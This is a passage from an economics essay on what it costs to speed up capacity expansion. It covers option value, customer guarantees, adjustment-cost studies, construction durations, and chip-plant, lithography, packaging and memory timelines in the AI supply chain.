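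The factory is worth $1.2bn on average, so starting now brings an expected gain of $200m, which would justify building under a conventional calculation. But if the company waits a year, it can build only in the good case and avoid the loss in the bad one. At an interest rate of 10%, a 50% chance of gaining $1bn next year is worth about $455m now. Waiting is therefore worth about $255m more than starting now.

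The company can also commit in stages. If design, permits and site preparation take the first year and cost only $100m, it can do that work now and decide whether to spend the other $900m when it knows more.

| Choice | Gain if demand lasts | Gain if demand collapses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit the full $1bn now | $1,000m | −$600m | $200m |
| Wait a year | $909m | $0 | $455m |
| Spend $100m now, decide on the rest later | $1,082m | −$100m | $491m |

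Starting small is the best of the three options, and if demand lasts, the factory opens as early as if the company had committed all the money now. It is better than waiting as long as the first year's work costs less than about $167m. A company can't start small this way if the factory needs most of its money at the beginning.

Majd and Pindyck analysed this kind of staged project in *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions* (1987). In their model, a company can spend only up to a maximum rate, earns nothing until the project is complete, and can stop if the outlook worsens. Dixit and Pindyck's textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) covers the wider theory. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982), McDonald and Siegel calculated that, with reasonable assumptions, it can pay to delay even a promising project until its benefits are twice its cost.

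A supplier may therefore wait even when its customers would pay far more. Suppose they offer higher prices for as long as the boom lasts, so that the factory is worth more than $2bn in the good case. A company that starts next year would also get those prices, so they are little reason to start now. In the example, the factory would have to be worth $7.6bn in the good case for committing everything now to be as good as waiting.

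This result depends on several assumptions. If the company could resell the factory for the full $1bn, starting now would be worth $500m and it would have no reason to wait. The result also depends on how much the company learns in a year. If the year's news points to the right outcome 75% of the time, waiting is worth $273m, still more than the $200m from starting now. If the news is right less than 65% of the time, the company should start now.

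The example also assumes that a company loses no business by starting late. That assumption may fit a turbine maker with a long queue and few rivals better than a memory maker, whose customers can switch to a competitor. If starting a year late cut the factory's value in the good case from $2bn to below $1.44bn, the company would do better to start immediately. But rivals can also make a new factory less attractive. If they all expanded and reduced its value in the good case to $1.5bn, committing now would lose $50m on average.

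Uncertainty about costs can favour starting or waiting, depending on its source. *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (Pindyck, 1992) separates two kinds. A company may not know how much time and material a difficult project will need, and because it can find out only by doing the work, this uncertainty is a reason to begin. Uncertainty about next year's labour and material prices favours waiting, since the company can learn them without building anything.

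There is some evidence that companies behave this way. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* compared the theory with decisions by Canadian copper mines to add capacity, and the theory explained both the size and the timing of the investments well. But copper mining suits the theory unusually well, because the ore stays in the ground while the owner waits and the price of copper is public. A turbine maker has to guess what a handful of AI companies will want years from now, and may lose sales by waiting.

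### Guarantees, deposits and customer-funded factories

Customers can persuade the turbine maker to start sooner by reducing what it loses if demand collapses. Suppose they contract to pay it $509m in that case, but only if it starts now. Its loss if demand collapses then falls from $600m to $91m, and committing the full $1bn now becomes as good as waiting. The customers have a 50% chance of having to pay, so their expected cost is about $255m.

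Getting the same result through higher prices would take another $5.6bn if demand lasts, for an expected cost of $2.8bn, or eleven times as much, because the company can collect the higher prices whether or not it hurries. A bonus that customers pay *only* for early delivery would need to be just $509m if demand lasts. So in Patel and Dean's hypothetical offer of $100bn extra for turbines, the condition of faster delivery could matter more than the size of the offer.

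A purchase guarantee can be a contract to buy a set number of turbines at a set price, whether or not the customer still needs them. A deposit that the supplier keeps if the customer cancels has a similar effect. It also gives the supplier cash to build with, and the supplier doesn't have to collect it later.

That last advantage could be important in AI because the event that would trigger the guarantee, a collapse in demand for computing, would also hurt the companies that had signed it. If the turbine maker expects to recover only 60% of the guarantee in a collapse, it needs one of about $850m instead of $509m. A guarantee from a large company with many other sources of income is therefore worth more to a supplier than the same guarantee from a start-up whose only business is AI.

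Customers can go further and pay for the factory themselves, leaving the supplier to run it. They then bear the whole $600m loss if demand collapses, but they choose when to build, and they may know their own plans better than the supplier does. In this example, they should build now rather than wait if having the turbines a year earlier in a boom would save them more than $509m. A company with tens of billions of dollars of chips waiting for power could easily save more than that.

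A dominant supplier may turn down a new factory even if a funder pays for it. The turbine maker that would earn only $8m a year more from selling 24 turbines instead of 20 would gain little, and its engineers would have to divide their time between sites. It would probably ask for a fee, or for a promise that the funder will buy all the extra output so that prices to other customers don't fall.

### When a whole industry hurries

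The convex cost in the first model is *internal*. It comes from disruption inside the company, such as stopping a production line or retraining staff, and does not depend on what other companies do. A company also faces *external* costs when its own demand, or that of other companies, raises the price of engineers and parts. Mussa (1977) combined the two in *External and internal adjustment costs and the theory of aggregate and firm investment*.

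Prices can rise much more when a whole industry rushes to build than when one company does. Suppose ten companies install equal amounts of equipment each year, and the suppliers of specialised labour and parts offer 2% more for every 1% rise in price. If one company doubles its order, total demand rises by 10% and the price by about 5%. If all ten do, the price rises by about 41%.

When only one company hurries, it pays 5% more on its own 20 units, but the other nine companies also pay 5% more on their 90. Those nine bear about four-fifths of the increase, so the company that caused it has little reason to hold back.

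Higher equipment prices also reduce how fast each company wants to grow. If equipment costs $p$ instead of 1, and $q$ still stands for the value of an installed unit, the investment rule becomes

$$\frac{I}{K} = \frac{q-p}{\beta}.$$

With $q$ at 2 and $\beta$ at 2, a company facing normal prices adds 50% a year. If everyone's orders have pushed the price up to 1.4, it adds only 30%. The value of a unit is also likely to fall. *Investment Notes*, teaching notes from Reed College, explains that more capacity in an industry lowers each firm's profit per unit of capital. Groth similarly warns that his results for a single firm hold wages and interest rates constant, though these usually change when many firms invest together.

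Some of this extra cost is money transferred from one party to another, unlike the output a factory loses when it stops work to install a machine. When an electrician's pay doubles, the electrician gains what the buyer loses. Higher pay also draws more people into the trade, but training them takes years, so in a short rush most of the money goes to people who were already qualified.

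## What statistical studies find about the cost of speed

Economic models explain why fast expansion might cost more, but not how much more. Economists have tried to measure the effect of speed on cost with data on industries, individual factories, roads, ships and oil facilities. Their estimates range from a large extra cost to a saving. They differ partly because the studies measured different things and partly because companies choose how fast to build, which makes fast and slow projects hard to compare.

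### Adjustment costs in industries and in single plants

Hall (2004), in *Measuring Factor Adjustment Costs*, used annual figures for broad American manufacturing industries. The data Hall used run from 1949 to 2000.

The method relies on each company's choice between installing a machine this year and installing it next year. Installing it this year brings an extra year of profit, but also an extra year of interest and wear. If fast expansion is expensive, the company also pays more to install the machine in a busy year than in a quiet one. A company that plans well keeps bringing machines forward until the gains and costs balance, a condition that economists call an *Euler equation*. If these adjustment costs were large, companies would pass up profit to avoid expanding in busy years. Hall found little sign of this, and concluded that there was relatively strong evidence against substantial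 adjustment costs for either machines or workers.

Cooper and Haltiwanger (2006), in *On the Nature of Capital Adjustment Costs*, studied individual American plants and reached a different result. They simulated plants' investment under assumed costs and adjusted those costs until the simulation matched real investment as closely as possible. The best match required both convex costs and non-convex ones, such as a fixed cost of expanding at all. Real plants often invest little for long periods and then invest a lot at once. About a tenth of them reduce their capital in an average year, though they may get much less for a used machine than they paid for it.

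Both results can be right. In an industry of 100 plants, each might expand by a fifth every five years, at a fixed cost of $2m each time. In a normal year 20 plants expand, at a total cost of $40m. If demand jumps and 40 expand, the total is $80m for twice as much new capacity. The cost per unit of new capacity is the same, so industry data would show no penalty for speed, even though the fixed cost is large enough to make each plant wait before expanding.

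Another problem is that the usual Euler equation assumes a company adjusts in every period. A plant that invests nothing for four years does not balance one year's costs against the next, so Cooper, Haltiwanger and Willis, in *Euler Equation Estimation for Discrete Choice Models*, had to extend the method to cover long gaps. In a broad industry some company is always investing, so industry totals hide these gaps. Hall examined whether combining many firms distorted the results, but industry totals remain a poor guide to a single plant's costs.

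Neither study measured how long projects took, so neither directly estimates the cost of finishing 10% sooner, but the quadratic formula gives a rough idea. A company with 100 units of capital and $\beta$ at 2 pays 8 to install 40 more over two years. Doing it in 1.8 years would cost 8.9, which is 0.9 more, or about 2% of the price of the machines. If Hall is right, $\beta$ is much smaller and so is the increase. Cooper and Haltiwanger's fixed costs would not change, because a plant pays them however long the expansion takes.

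### How long projects take

*The Facts About Time* (Koeva Brooks, 2000) collected construction times for new plants from newspapers and trade journals, for a sample of companies in the American Compustat database. The average was about two years in most industries. It did not change with the business cycle and generally did not depend on the size of the project. Only 9% of the companies delayed or abandoned their plans, though that figure may be too low, since companies have more reason to announce a plant than a delay.

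A much larger set of records gives a similar typical time but a wider spread. Fernandes and Rigato (2025), in *K Wasn't Built in a Day*, used a database of over 100,000 Indian construction projects and could follow about 43,000 of them from announcement to completion. The median project took two and a half years and the average three and a half. Here, larger projects did take longer. A 1% increase in cost went with a 0.18% increase in duration, so a project costing ten times as much took about 50% longer. A project's industry explained only 30% of the variation in duration, so two projects of the same type often took very different times.

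Glancy, Kurtzman and Loewenstein (2024), in *Shovel Ready Projects and Commercial Construction Activity's Long and Variable Lags*, tracked American commercial building projects through both planning and construction. Projects that reached construction had spent about a year and a half in planning on average, roughly as long as they then took to build. If each stage takes 18 months, cutting construction time by 10% shortens the whole project by only 5%.

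Developers abandoned nearly half of the projects they had begun to plan, and fewer when property prices were rising. An earlier version of the paper, *On Commercial Construction Activity's Long and Variable Lags*, put the share at about a third, so the figure depends on how one counts. Glancy and colleagues also found that supply responds more to demand when developers have many projects ready to start. Keeping a stock of sites with finished plans and permits therefore saves time later, though some of those sites will never be built on.

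Planning has also become slower. According to HPAC's *Study commercial construction planning times long and getting longer*, Millar, Oliner and Sichel analysed about 82,000 American projects that entered planning between 1999 and 2010. Planning took 17 months on average and lengthened by three to four months over the period. *Time-to-plan lags for commercial construction projects* (2012), their paper, links differences in planning time between places partly to regulation, but gives only anecdotal evidence that regulation also caused the slowdown.

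These duration figures measure how long projects took at the pace their owners chose. They don't include what it would have cost to finish sooner, and another owner might have been able to pay for a faster pace.

### Why fast projects can look cheap

Hawk and Pacheco‐de‐Almeida studied 459 oil and gas investments made around the world from 1997 to 2010 and found that haste raised costs in only 12% of projects. They estimated that a company would save an average of $6.3m for every month it cut from a project. At that rate, finishing a facility that takes 30 months to build 10% sooner would save about $19m, or nearly 4% of the total if it cost $500m.

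Part of this is easy to believe, because companies pay for site offices, hired cranes, supervisors and interest for longer when a project is long. But it is odd that nearly nine companies in ten would pass up so much money, and there is another explanation for at least some of the pattern.

Consider two invented companies building the same kind of facility:

| | Chosen schedule | Faster schedule it rejected |
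|---|---|---|
| Able company | 24 months, $800m | 20 months, $850m |
| Less able company | 36 months, $1,000m | 32 months, $1,050m |

Each company would have to pay $12.5m for every month saved. An analyst who sees only the schedules the companies chose would find that the faster project took 12 months less and cost $200m less, and might conclude that speed saves about $17m a month. But if the less able company ordered its builders to hurry, its costs would go up.

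Pacheco-de-Almeida, Hawk and Yeung (2015) point out in *The Right Speed and Its Value* that the most profitable speed is higher for a company that is naturally good at building fast. Differences between projects create the same problem, because bad ground or a late design change makes a project both slow and expensive.

Studies can also overstate the cost of speed. Owners hurry the projects that are worth most to them, and these may be larger or have costlier equipment. The analyst would then blame haste for costs the owner would have paid anyway. Controlling for size, location and type of facility helps, but the records rarely show how urgently the owner wanted the project or how good the site manager was.

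One way to avoid comparing different projects is to ask managers what the same project would have cost at another speed. Edwin Mansfield did this for industrial innovations around 1970, and F. M. Scherer had studied similar trade-offs in research and weapons development in the 1960s. Both found that faster development cost more. This older work is usually summarised as showing that cutting development time by 1% adds 1–2% to the cost, so a 10% cut would add roughly 10–20%. The square-root formula for time compression gives 11% for the same cut.

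I would not apply those figures to a building, however, and the managers were guessing about schedules they had never tried.

Haste can also cause losses that don't appear in construction budgets. Srikanth, Anand and Stan (2021) found in *The origins of time compression diseconomies* that British fertility clinics that built up experience faster had lower success rates, especially if they mainly treated complex cases. Fertility clinics are very different from chip plants, but staff at chip plants also learn by doing. A plant that opens early and then makes many faulty chips has saved less time than its opening date suggests.

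### When somebody else changes the speed

A better test needs an event that changes how much a company wants to hurry without changing the project itself. Fernandes and Rigato found one in an audit of Indian banks. From 2015, the Reserve Bank of India made banks set aside more money against bad loans, and the banks hit hardest cut their lending. Only some construction companies happened to borrow from those banks.

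Companies more exposed to trouble with their banks finished projects sooner. If construction time were fixed, as in Prescott and Kydland's model, such trouble would not change completion dates, except perhaps by stopping work. In Fernandes and Rigato's preferred estimate, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure raised the chance of completing a project in a given quarter by 5.7%, from about 4.0% to 4.2%. The same increase led companies to start 7.6% fewer new projects.

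Fernandes and Rigato argue that companies short of credit pay to hurry because money soon becomes more valuable to them compared with money later. If a nearly finished factory will be worth $100m on completion, finishing it a quarter early is worth about $1m at an interest rate of 1% a quarter and about $3m at 3%. The larger gain may be enough to justify overtime. A factory that nobody has started becomes less attractive at the higher rate, because its income is years away. The data fit this account, since the companies sped up projects that seemed close to completion and slowed those they had just begun.

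The estimate could be wrong if companies finished sooner by building less. Fernandes and Rigato repeated the analysis without the projects whose scope was easiest to cut, and got similar results. A bigger limitation is that they observed how fast companies built but not what they paid for the speed. They inferred that cost from a model in which building faster than a certain pace adds a cost that rises with the square of the excess.

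Their median values imply an approximate price for cutting a project's duration by a share $c$. If the company spends at a steady rate, the extra cost as a share of the normal cost is

$$1.25\,\frac{c^2}{1-c}.$$

Cutting the duration by 10% from the costless pace then adds 1.4% to the cost, a 20% cut adds 6%, and halving the time adds 62%. A company already building 15% faster than the costless pace would pay about 5% more for a further 10% cut. These are the most useful numbers in this literature for a single project, but they get less reliable as the cut gets larger, because the audit changed speeds by only a few per cent. The estimate for halving a project's duration depends almost entirely on the assumption that the penalty is quadratic. The model also has no minimum duration.

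Governments sometimes pay for speed. In *Procurement Contracting With Time Incentives*, Lewis and Bajari (2011) studied highway contracts that California awarded between 2003 and 2008. In some of them, contractors bid a number of days as well as a price. If the state values a day at $20,000, a bid of $10.6m and 150 days beats one of $10m and 200 days, because the price plus the value of the days is $13.6m instead of $14m.

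Lewis and Bajari compared these contracts with similar ones awarded on price alone. Contractors finished the time-incentive projects 30–40% sooner, and commuters gained more from the early opening than the state paid in higher bids. In a 2009 working paper on the same contracts, they put the net gain at $359m, or 6.8% of the total contract value. That figure is the value of the time saved minus its cost, so it doesn't show how much it would cost to cut construction time by 10%. State officials chose which roads got the incentives, and probably chose urgent ones. Still, a reduction of a third is far more than the Indian companies managed, and it suggests that work under ordinary road contracts could be finished much sooner.

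Construction takes longer partly because people don't work very hard on some days. In *Moral Hazard, Incentive Contracts and Risk*, Lewis and Bajari used daily records of planned and actual working hours on Minnesota highway projects and found that contractors' pace depended on their incentives. They calculated that charging contractors a tenth of the cost of traffic delays for each day the work took would bring a net benefit of $267,000 per contract and add little risk for them.

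### When a whole industry orders at once

Shipping is a closer match than road building for gas turbines or chipmaking tools, because buyers of large ships depend on a limited number of shipyards, while road builders can usually hire another crew. A new ship takes at least 18 months to arrive, and longer when the yards are full, according to *Disentangling demand and supply shocks in the shipping freight market*. Large container ships often take two to four years.

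Kalouptsidi (2014), in *Time to Build and Fluctuations in Bulk Shipping*, estimated how construction delays affect the market for ships that carry cargo such as ore and grain. She used second-hand prices to infer the value of a ship that is ready to sail. She then compared the real market, where delivery times lengthen during an ordering boom, with simulated markets where delivery times are constant or zero. Prices were lower when delivery times were constant, and lower still when ships arrived without delay. Delays therefore raise prices partly because they lengthen when demand for ships is highest.

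The results do not show how much it costs to get delivery 10% faster, though second-hand prices could in principle. If a new ship costs $50m for delivery in three years and a similar second-hand ship costs $60m today, a buyer can avoid the wait by paying $10m more. But this only transfers an existing ship to a new owner, so it adds no capacity overall.

Koeva Brooks did not find that factories take longer to build in booms, which seems to contradict the evidence from shipping. The likely reason is that factory construction draws on many local builders and an ordinary boom raises demand for them only modestly, while ship orders can rise several times over and all go to the same yards.

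### From ordinary growth to doubling in a year or two

Most of these estimates come from industries whose capacity grows by a few per cent a year. Parts of the AI supply chain would have to double in a year or two. The estimates are little help in predicting the cost of growing that fast, because cost curves that look alike at low speeds can differ widely at high speeds.

Suppose that at 5% growth a year, adjustment costs add 0.5% to the price of new equipment, which a statistician could easily miss. When capacity doubles in a year, they will add 10% if the extra cost per machine rises in proportion to the growth rate, as in the quadratic model, and 200% if it rises with the square of the growth rate. A statistician could hardly distinguish these two cases using data from ordinary years, so Hall's finding of small adjustment costs is compatible with either.

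Comparisons between companies can also miss the costs that arise when a whole industry hurries. To isolate the effect of the bank audit, Fernandes and Rigato removed changes that affected all companies in the same industry or state in the same year. This also removed any rise in wages or equipment prices that all those companies faced. Their 1.4% is therefore the cost to one company of hurrying while others build at the usual pace.

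The findings about slack in the schedule probably apply better to AI projects. If a contractor works short days or a design waits months for approval, an owner can recover that time however fast the industry is growing. But the owner can recover it only once, and companies already in a hurry have presumably recovered some of it. Shipping is the better guide for suppliers with full order books, and in that industry more orders made the wait longer.

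## How long chip plants and their tools take

In April 2026, TSMC's head, C.C. Wei, said on the company's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new chip plant takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up, and that there are "no shortcuts". At that pace, a plant started at the end of 2026 would reach full output between late 2029 and late 2031.

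Wei was answering a question about a possible competitor, so he had a reason to make the job sound hard. Records of past projects suggest he was about right for plants in Taiwan and optimistic for those in the United States.

### The steps and how they overlap

The owner first needs a suitable site. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a policy brief for a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the requirements. A plant can occupy hundreds of acres, and the ground must be almost free of vibration from earthquakes, roads and railways. It may use five million gallons of water a day and as much electricity as 50,000 homes. Companies often buy more land than they need at first, which saves them from having to find another site when they expand.

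Permits and design come next. Exyte, an engineering company that has worked on nearly 300 chip plants, puts the time before construction at 6 months in Taiwan and 14 in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. Exyte also says permits and design can take up to 13 months in Taiwan and 20 in the United States, but it uses the shorter times in its totals. Either design work continues for six or seven months after construction begins, or the totals are for projects that go well.

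Builders then put up the shell, fit out the cleanroom and install the utilities, which include very pure water, gases, cooling and exhaust systems. These jobs overlap, because crews can fit out one end of the building while others are still enclosing the other. According to Exyte, this work takes 13 months in Taiwan and 24 in the United States. A large plant needs 83,000 tons of steel, 5,600 miles of cable and 30–40 million hours of work.

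The owner orders the tools long before the building is ready. A large cleanroom holds about 2,000 of them, each with around 50 connections to power, water, gases and drains, so technicians must make about 100,000 connections. One of ASML's most advanced lithography machines arrives in 40 freight containers. At TSMC's second Arizona plant, tool installation was due to begin in October 2026 and volume production is due in the third quarter of 2027, nine to eleven months later.

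Qualification overlaps with installation. Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026), a German summary of Taiwanese reporting, gives the first half of 2027 as the expected start for the first lines at TSMC's 3-nm plant in Arizona, before volume production. Engineers can test those lines while technicians are still connecting others. Testing the whole process takes at least about three months, because a wafer takes that long to pass through it.

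During ramp-up, the owner adds tools while engineers raise the *yield*, the share of chips that work. If output rises steadily from zero to its full level over 18 months, the plant produces only nine months' worth of full output in that time. Because each wafer takes three months to make, engineers have time for only about six successive rounds of corrections.

### Two sets of figures

VerWey used an industry database of 635 chip plants built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. On average, production began 682 days after construction started, or a little over 22 months. Japan was fastest at 584 days, followed by South Korea at 620 and Taiwan at 654. China averaged 701.

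VerWey's figure of 736 days is an average for the Americas, although the market research firm TrendForce and others have reported it as the US average. In the United States alone, the average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s.

Exyte's totals start earlier, with permits and design. They are 19 months for Taiwan, 23 for Singapore and Malaysia, 34 for Europe and 38 for the United States. Their end point is less clear. Semiconductor Digest's report of a talk by Exyte's Herbert Blaschitz describes the 38 months as ending when a plant can start making wafers. But Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* counts Taiwan's 19 months only to "handover", which normally means when the builder passes the building to its owner.

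A comparison with VerWey's data favours handover. In the 2010s, Taiwanese plants took about 21 months from the start of construction to production, eight months longer than Exyte's construction time. American plants took about 30 months, six months longer. Tool installation and qualification would account for gaps of about that size. The two sources cover different plants, so this is only a rough way to combine them:

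| Step | Taiwan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Permits and design before construction | 6 months | 14 months |
| Construction to handover | 13 months | 24 months |
| Tool installation and qualification | About 8 months | About 6 months |
| Ramp-up | 12–24 months | 12–24 months |
| Total to full output | 39–51 months | 56–68 months |

Before ramp-up, the Taiwanese plant takes 27 months, which is within Wei's two to three years. The American plant takes 44.

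The slower plants also cost more. Blaschitz said that construction costs about twice as much in the West as in Taiwan, while Exyte's page gives a premium of at least 50% over Asia. Tools make up over 80% of a plant's cost and are priced similarly everywhere, so doubling construction costs adds about 20% to the total, or $4 billion for a $20 billion plant. The extra spending doesn't make construction faster, so a simple comparison of plants would wrongly suggest that building faster saves money, as it would for the oil facilities in Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida's study.

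### Permits, night shifts and experience

According to Exyte's figures, American plants take 19 months longer than Taiwanese ones. Eight of those months come before construction and eleven during it. Faster permits could therefore remove less than half of the gap, unless permit problems also delay work after construction begins.

VerWey blames American regulation for part of the delay, but his data start with construction, so they cannot show how long builders waited for permits to begin or whether that wait caused the rise from 665 days to 918. Greater technical complexity does not fully explain the rise either, because Taiwan's average went up only from 610 days to 642 over the same period.

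The American average for the 2010s also comes from 22 plants, so one unusual project could change it a lot. Intel began building Fab 42 in Arizona in 2011, left it empty for years when demand was weak, and started production there in 2020. If the database counts it as a single nine-year project, the other 21 plants averaged about 805 days.

Clean Air Act permits can take 12–18 months for some large projects, according to a White House report that VerWey cites, though the Environmental Protection Agency has since set a goal of six months. Plants may also need approval to fill wetlands or change local zoning. Federal environmental impact statements took 4.5 years on average across all kinds of projects, but a privately funded chip plant may not need one. In 2021 VerWey feared that federal subsidies would trigger these reviews, but Congress later exempted some subsidised plants.

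Local opposition can still delay a plant after Congress has acted. Tom's Hardware's *CHIPS Act beneficiaries 'mired in NIMBY fights and two-year permits'* reported that environmental reviews and protests held up a Micron memory plant in New York, an SK Hynix memory plant in Indiana and a packaging plant in Arizona. It put the cost of delay at $5 million a day.

Governments can do some of the preparation before a company arrives. Singapore offers plots that already have power and roads, and finished buildings designed to limit vibration. Governments can also make permits more flexible. Regulators allowed an Intel plant in Oregon to change its equipment without new approval as long as its total emissions stayed under a limit. Intel made 150–200 changes this way, which VerWey says saved hundreds of working days.

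Another reason Taiwan builds quickly is that construction continues around the clock. If a plant needs 35 million hours of work and each person works 2,000 hours a year, finishing in 24 months takes about 8,750 people, and finishing in 13 months takes about 16,000. If all 16,000 worked the day shift, the site would probably be too crowded. With three equal shifts, only about 5,400 people would be there at once.

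An American owner could afford night shifts if it could find the workers. If each day of delay cost $5 million, building a plant in 13 months instead of 24 would save about $1.7 billion, so the owner could pay a third more for a $5 billion building and still break even. But Exyte expects the United States to need about 60,000 workers to build chip plants through the end of the decade. If several owners added night shifts at the same time, they would compete for the same electricians and pipefitters.

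Experience in building chip plants is hard to acquire. Blaschitz said Taiwanese construction drawings contain half the detail of Western ones because the crews build chip plants all the time and already know what to do. He recommends testing a digital model of the plant before construction to catch mistakes early. Exyte, which sells this service, reports lower energy use and operating costs at a German plant but does not report a shorter schedule.

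### TSMC in Arizona, and plants elsewhere

TSMC has built several plants in Arizona, so its record there is a good test of whether experience makes later plants faster to build. It announced the first plant in 2020 and began construction in April 2021. In 2023 it delayed the start of production from 2024 to 2025, saying it lacked skilled workers to install the equipment. It recovered some of the lost time and started volume production at the end of 2024.

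TSMC had begun the second plant by December 2022 and planned to open it in 2026, but later postponed production to 2028. In January 2026 it moved the date forward to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner, according to The Tribune's *TSMC advances Arizona Fab 2 mass production to second half of 2027*. By October the date was the third quarter of 2027. NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看！營收、獲利單季新高 德州擴廠有新進展* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of TSMC's latest guidance, described this as slightly early, though it is still later than the original 2026 date.

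Tools will start to arrive at the third plant in September 2027, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). Production there will start in 2028 at the earliest, according to *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (周, 2026).

| Arizona plant | Construction began | Tools began to arrive | Volume production | Start to production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | April 2021 | December 2022 | End of 2024 | About 3½ years |
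| Second | By December 2022 | Late 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 (planned) | Over 4½ years |
| Third | April 2025 | September 2027 (planned) | 2028 at the earliest (planned) | At least 2¾ years |

The clearest improvement is in the last stage, from the first tools to volume production. This took about two years at the first plant, and TSMC expects it to take less than one at the second. That fits with Hartware's report that TSMC was hiring more specialists in cleanroom systems. Hartware also reported that building a plant abroad now takes four or five quarters instead of six. That is too short to cover everything from groundbreaking to production, so the figure probably covers only part of the work.

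The second plant took longer overall largely because TSMC was in less of a hurry. It had finished the building by April 2026 but did not plan to install tools until October. This slack in the schedule meant TSMC could speed up the project somewhat once customers wanted the chips sooner.

TSMC is also preparing later plants while it builds earlier ones. It was applying for a permit for the fourth plant in January 2026 and preparing the site in July. *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona* (James, 2026) reported that on 16 July the company committed that sum to at least four more plants and to packaging facilities, bringing its planned American investment to $265 billion. *TSMC Schedules Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (EconoTimes, 2026) gave 4 December as the groundbreaking date for the fifth phase, less than five months after the announcement. TSMC could start so soon partly because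 it already owned additional land in Arizona.

Announcements can make construction look faster than it is. In April 2026, TSMC said it was adding a plant in Tainan, Taiwan, that would start volume production in the first half of 2027. That is only nine to fourteen months after the announcement, too short a time to build an advanced chip plant, so work on the site or the building must already have been well under way. In October, TSMC announced another Tainan plant, planned for the first half of 2028.

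TSMC's first plant in Kumamoto, Japan, is known for being built quickly. Construction began in April 2022, with crews working around the clock, and the plant opened in February 2024. Volume production started at the end of that year, 32 months after construction began. That is almost a year faster than the first Arizona plant, though Kumamoto makes older and simpler types of chip. But 32 months is still much longer than VerWey's average of 19 months for Japan. Plants may have become bigger and harder to equip, or VerWey's data may run to the first production wafers rather than to volume production.

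A chip plant can be delayed for years when its owner no longer needs it soon. Intel planned to open its Ohio plant in 2025, and TrendForce reported a delay to the end of 2026. In February 2025 Intel moved the start of production to 2030 or 2031, saying that it wanted to match its spending to demand. A firm order from a large customer might have prevented that delay, but better construction methods would not have.

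### Lithography machines and their mirrors

The most advanced chips need machines that print with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML makes them. It shipped 44 of the standard type in 2025 and planned to make about 65 in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). ASML intends to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and is considering another 30% in 2028, which would bring output to about 85 machines and then 110. In October 2026 it said these increases would not meet demand in either year. Some customers were already asking about machines for 2029 and 2030.

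ASML could manage an increase of almost half in one year partly because it had prepared earlier. In November 2022 it planned enough capacity to make 90 EUV machines a year by 2025 or 2026, but then sold fewer than expected. Its new target for 2027 is still slightly below that plan.

Each EUV machine needs very precise mirrors instead of lenses, because glass absorbs EUV light. The German company Zeiss makes these mirrors. Technicians polish each one, measure it, correct the remaining errors and measure it again. Zeiss can make more mirrors by adding equipment and training people, but each mirror still has to go through these steps in order.

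Demand also swings more for suppliers further up the chain. Suppose chipmakers own 300 lithography machines. To expand by 20% in a year, they need 60 more. To expand by 40%, they need 120, so the toolmaker has to double its output. They then own 420 machines, so if growth returns to 20%, they need only 84 more. The toolmaker's enlarged factory then runs at 70% of capacity, even though its customers are still growing quickly.

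Orders swing even more for the mirror maker's suppliers. In the first year, the mirror maker has to double its capacity, so it orders a lot of polishing equipment. In the second year, it already has more than it needs and orders none. Its suppliers therefore have good reason to make customers wait instead of building a factory for one exceptional year.

Chipmakers can get some extra capacity without buying more machines. ASML's next standard EUV model, due in early 2027, will process 260 wafers an hour instead of 230, or 13% more. If all 85 machines in 2027 were this model, they would add 48% more printing capacity than the 65 from 2026. ASML also sells upgrades for machines chipmakers already own. These upgrades add capacity much sooner than a new plant can, and they helped push ASML's service and upgrade revenue €400 million above its forecast in the third quarter.

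### Packaging grew quickly, but memory is still short

TSMC's main method of joining processors to memory is CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). TSMC more than doubled its CoWoS capacity in 2024 and planned to double it again in 2025. Packaging uses larger patterns than chipmaking and does not need EUV machines, so TSMC could fit some of the work into existing buildings. In 2024 it bought a display factory in Tainan for this purpose instead of building a new one.

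Packaging is also cheaper to expand. In July 2026, TSMC expected to spend 10–20% of its capital budget on packaging, testing and the masks that carry chip patterns, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). That is $6–13 billion, compared with $42–51 billion for its most advanced chipmaking processes.

Packaging was still in short supply in October. NOWnews reported Wei as saying that TSMC expands CoWoS substantially every year but struggles to meet demand. One reason is that packages are getting larger. TSMC now makes packages 5.5 times the area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and is developing others of 9 and 14 times that area. If total packaging area doubles while the typical package grows from 5.5 to 9 times that area, TSMC can make only 22% more packages, though each one holds more computing power.

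Memory has been slower to expand because it needs full chip plants, and some of the most advanced memory also needs EUV machines. Micron estimates that high-bandwidth memory uses about three times as much wafer area as ordinary memory for the same amount of storage. A memory maker that switches an existing line to AI products therefore leaves much less memory for phone and computer makers.

The shortage partly results from decisions companies made several years ago. Memory prices collapsed in 2022, and SK Hynix said that October that it would cut its 2023 investment by more than half. Companies could not be producing chips in 2026 at plants they chose not to start in 2023.

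Memory makers are now spending heavily, and ASML expects its sales of memory-related equipment to rise by about 75% in 2026. But Reuters reported in August that SK Hynix's chief executive expected the shortage to last through 2030. That is plausible on Wei's timetable, since plants started in 2026 would reach full output between 2029 and 2031. How long the shortage lasts also depends on how much memory AI companies want by then. A chief executive who is negotiating long contracts also benefits if customers expect a long shortage.

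### Could chip buyers pay for more plants?

Patel and Dean showed that chip buyers can easily afford new plants. TSMC, which held $106 billion in cash and securities at the end of March 2026, can afford them too. Its investment has already risen sharply. It spent $101 billion in the previous three years combined and expected in October to spend $60–64 billion in 2026 alone, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). For 2027, analysts expected $75 billion on average and UBS expected $90 billion, according to 张's *台积电法说会* (2026).

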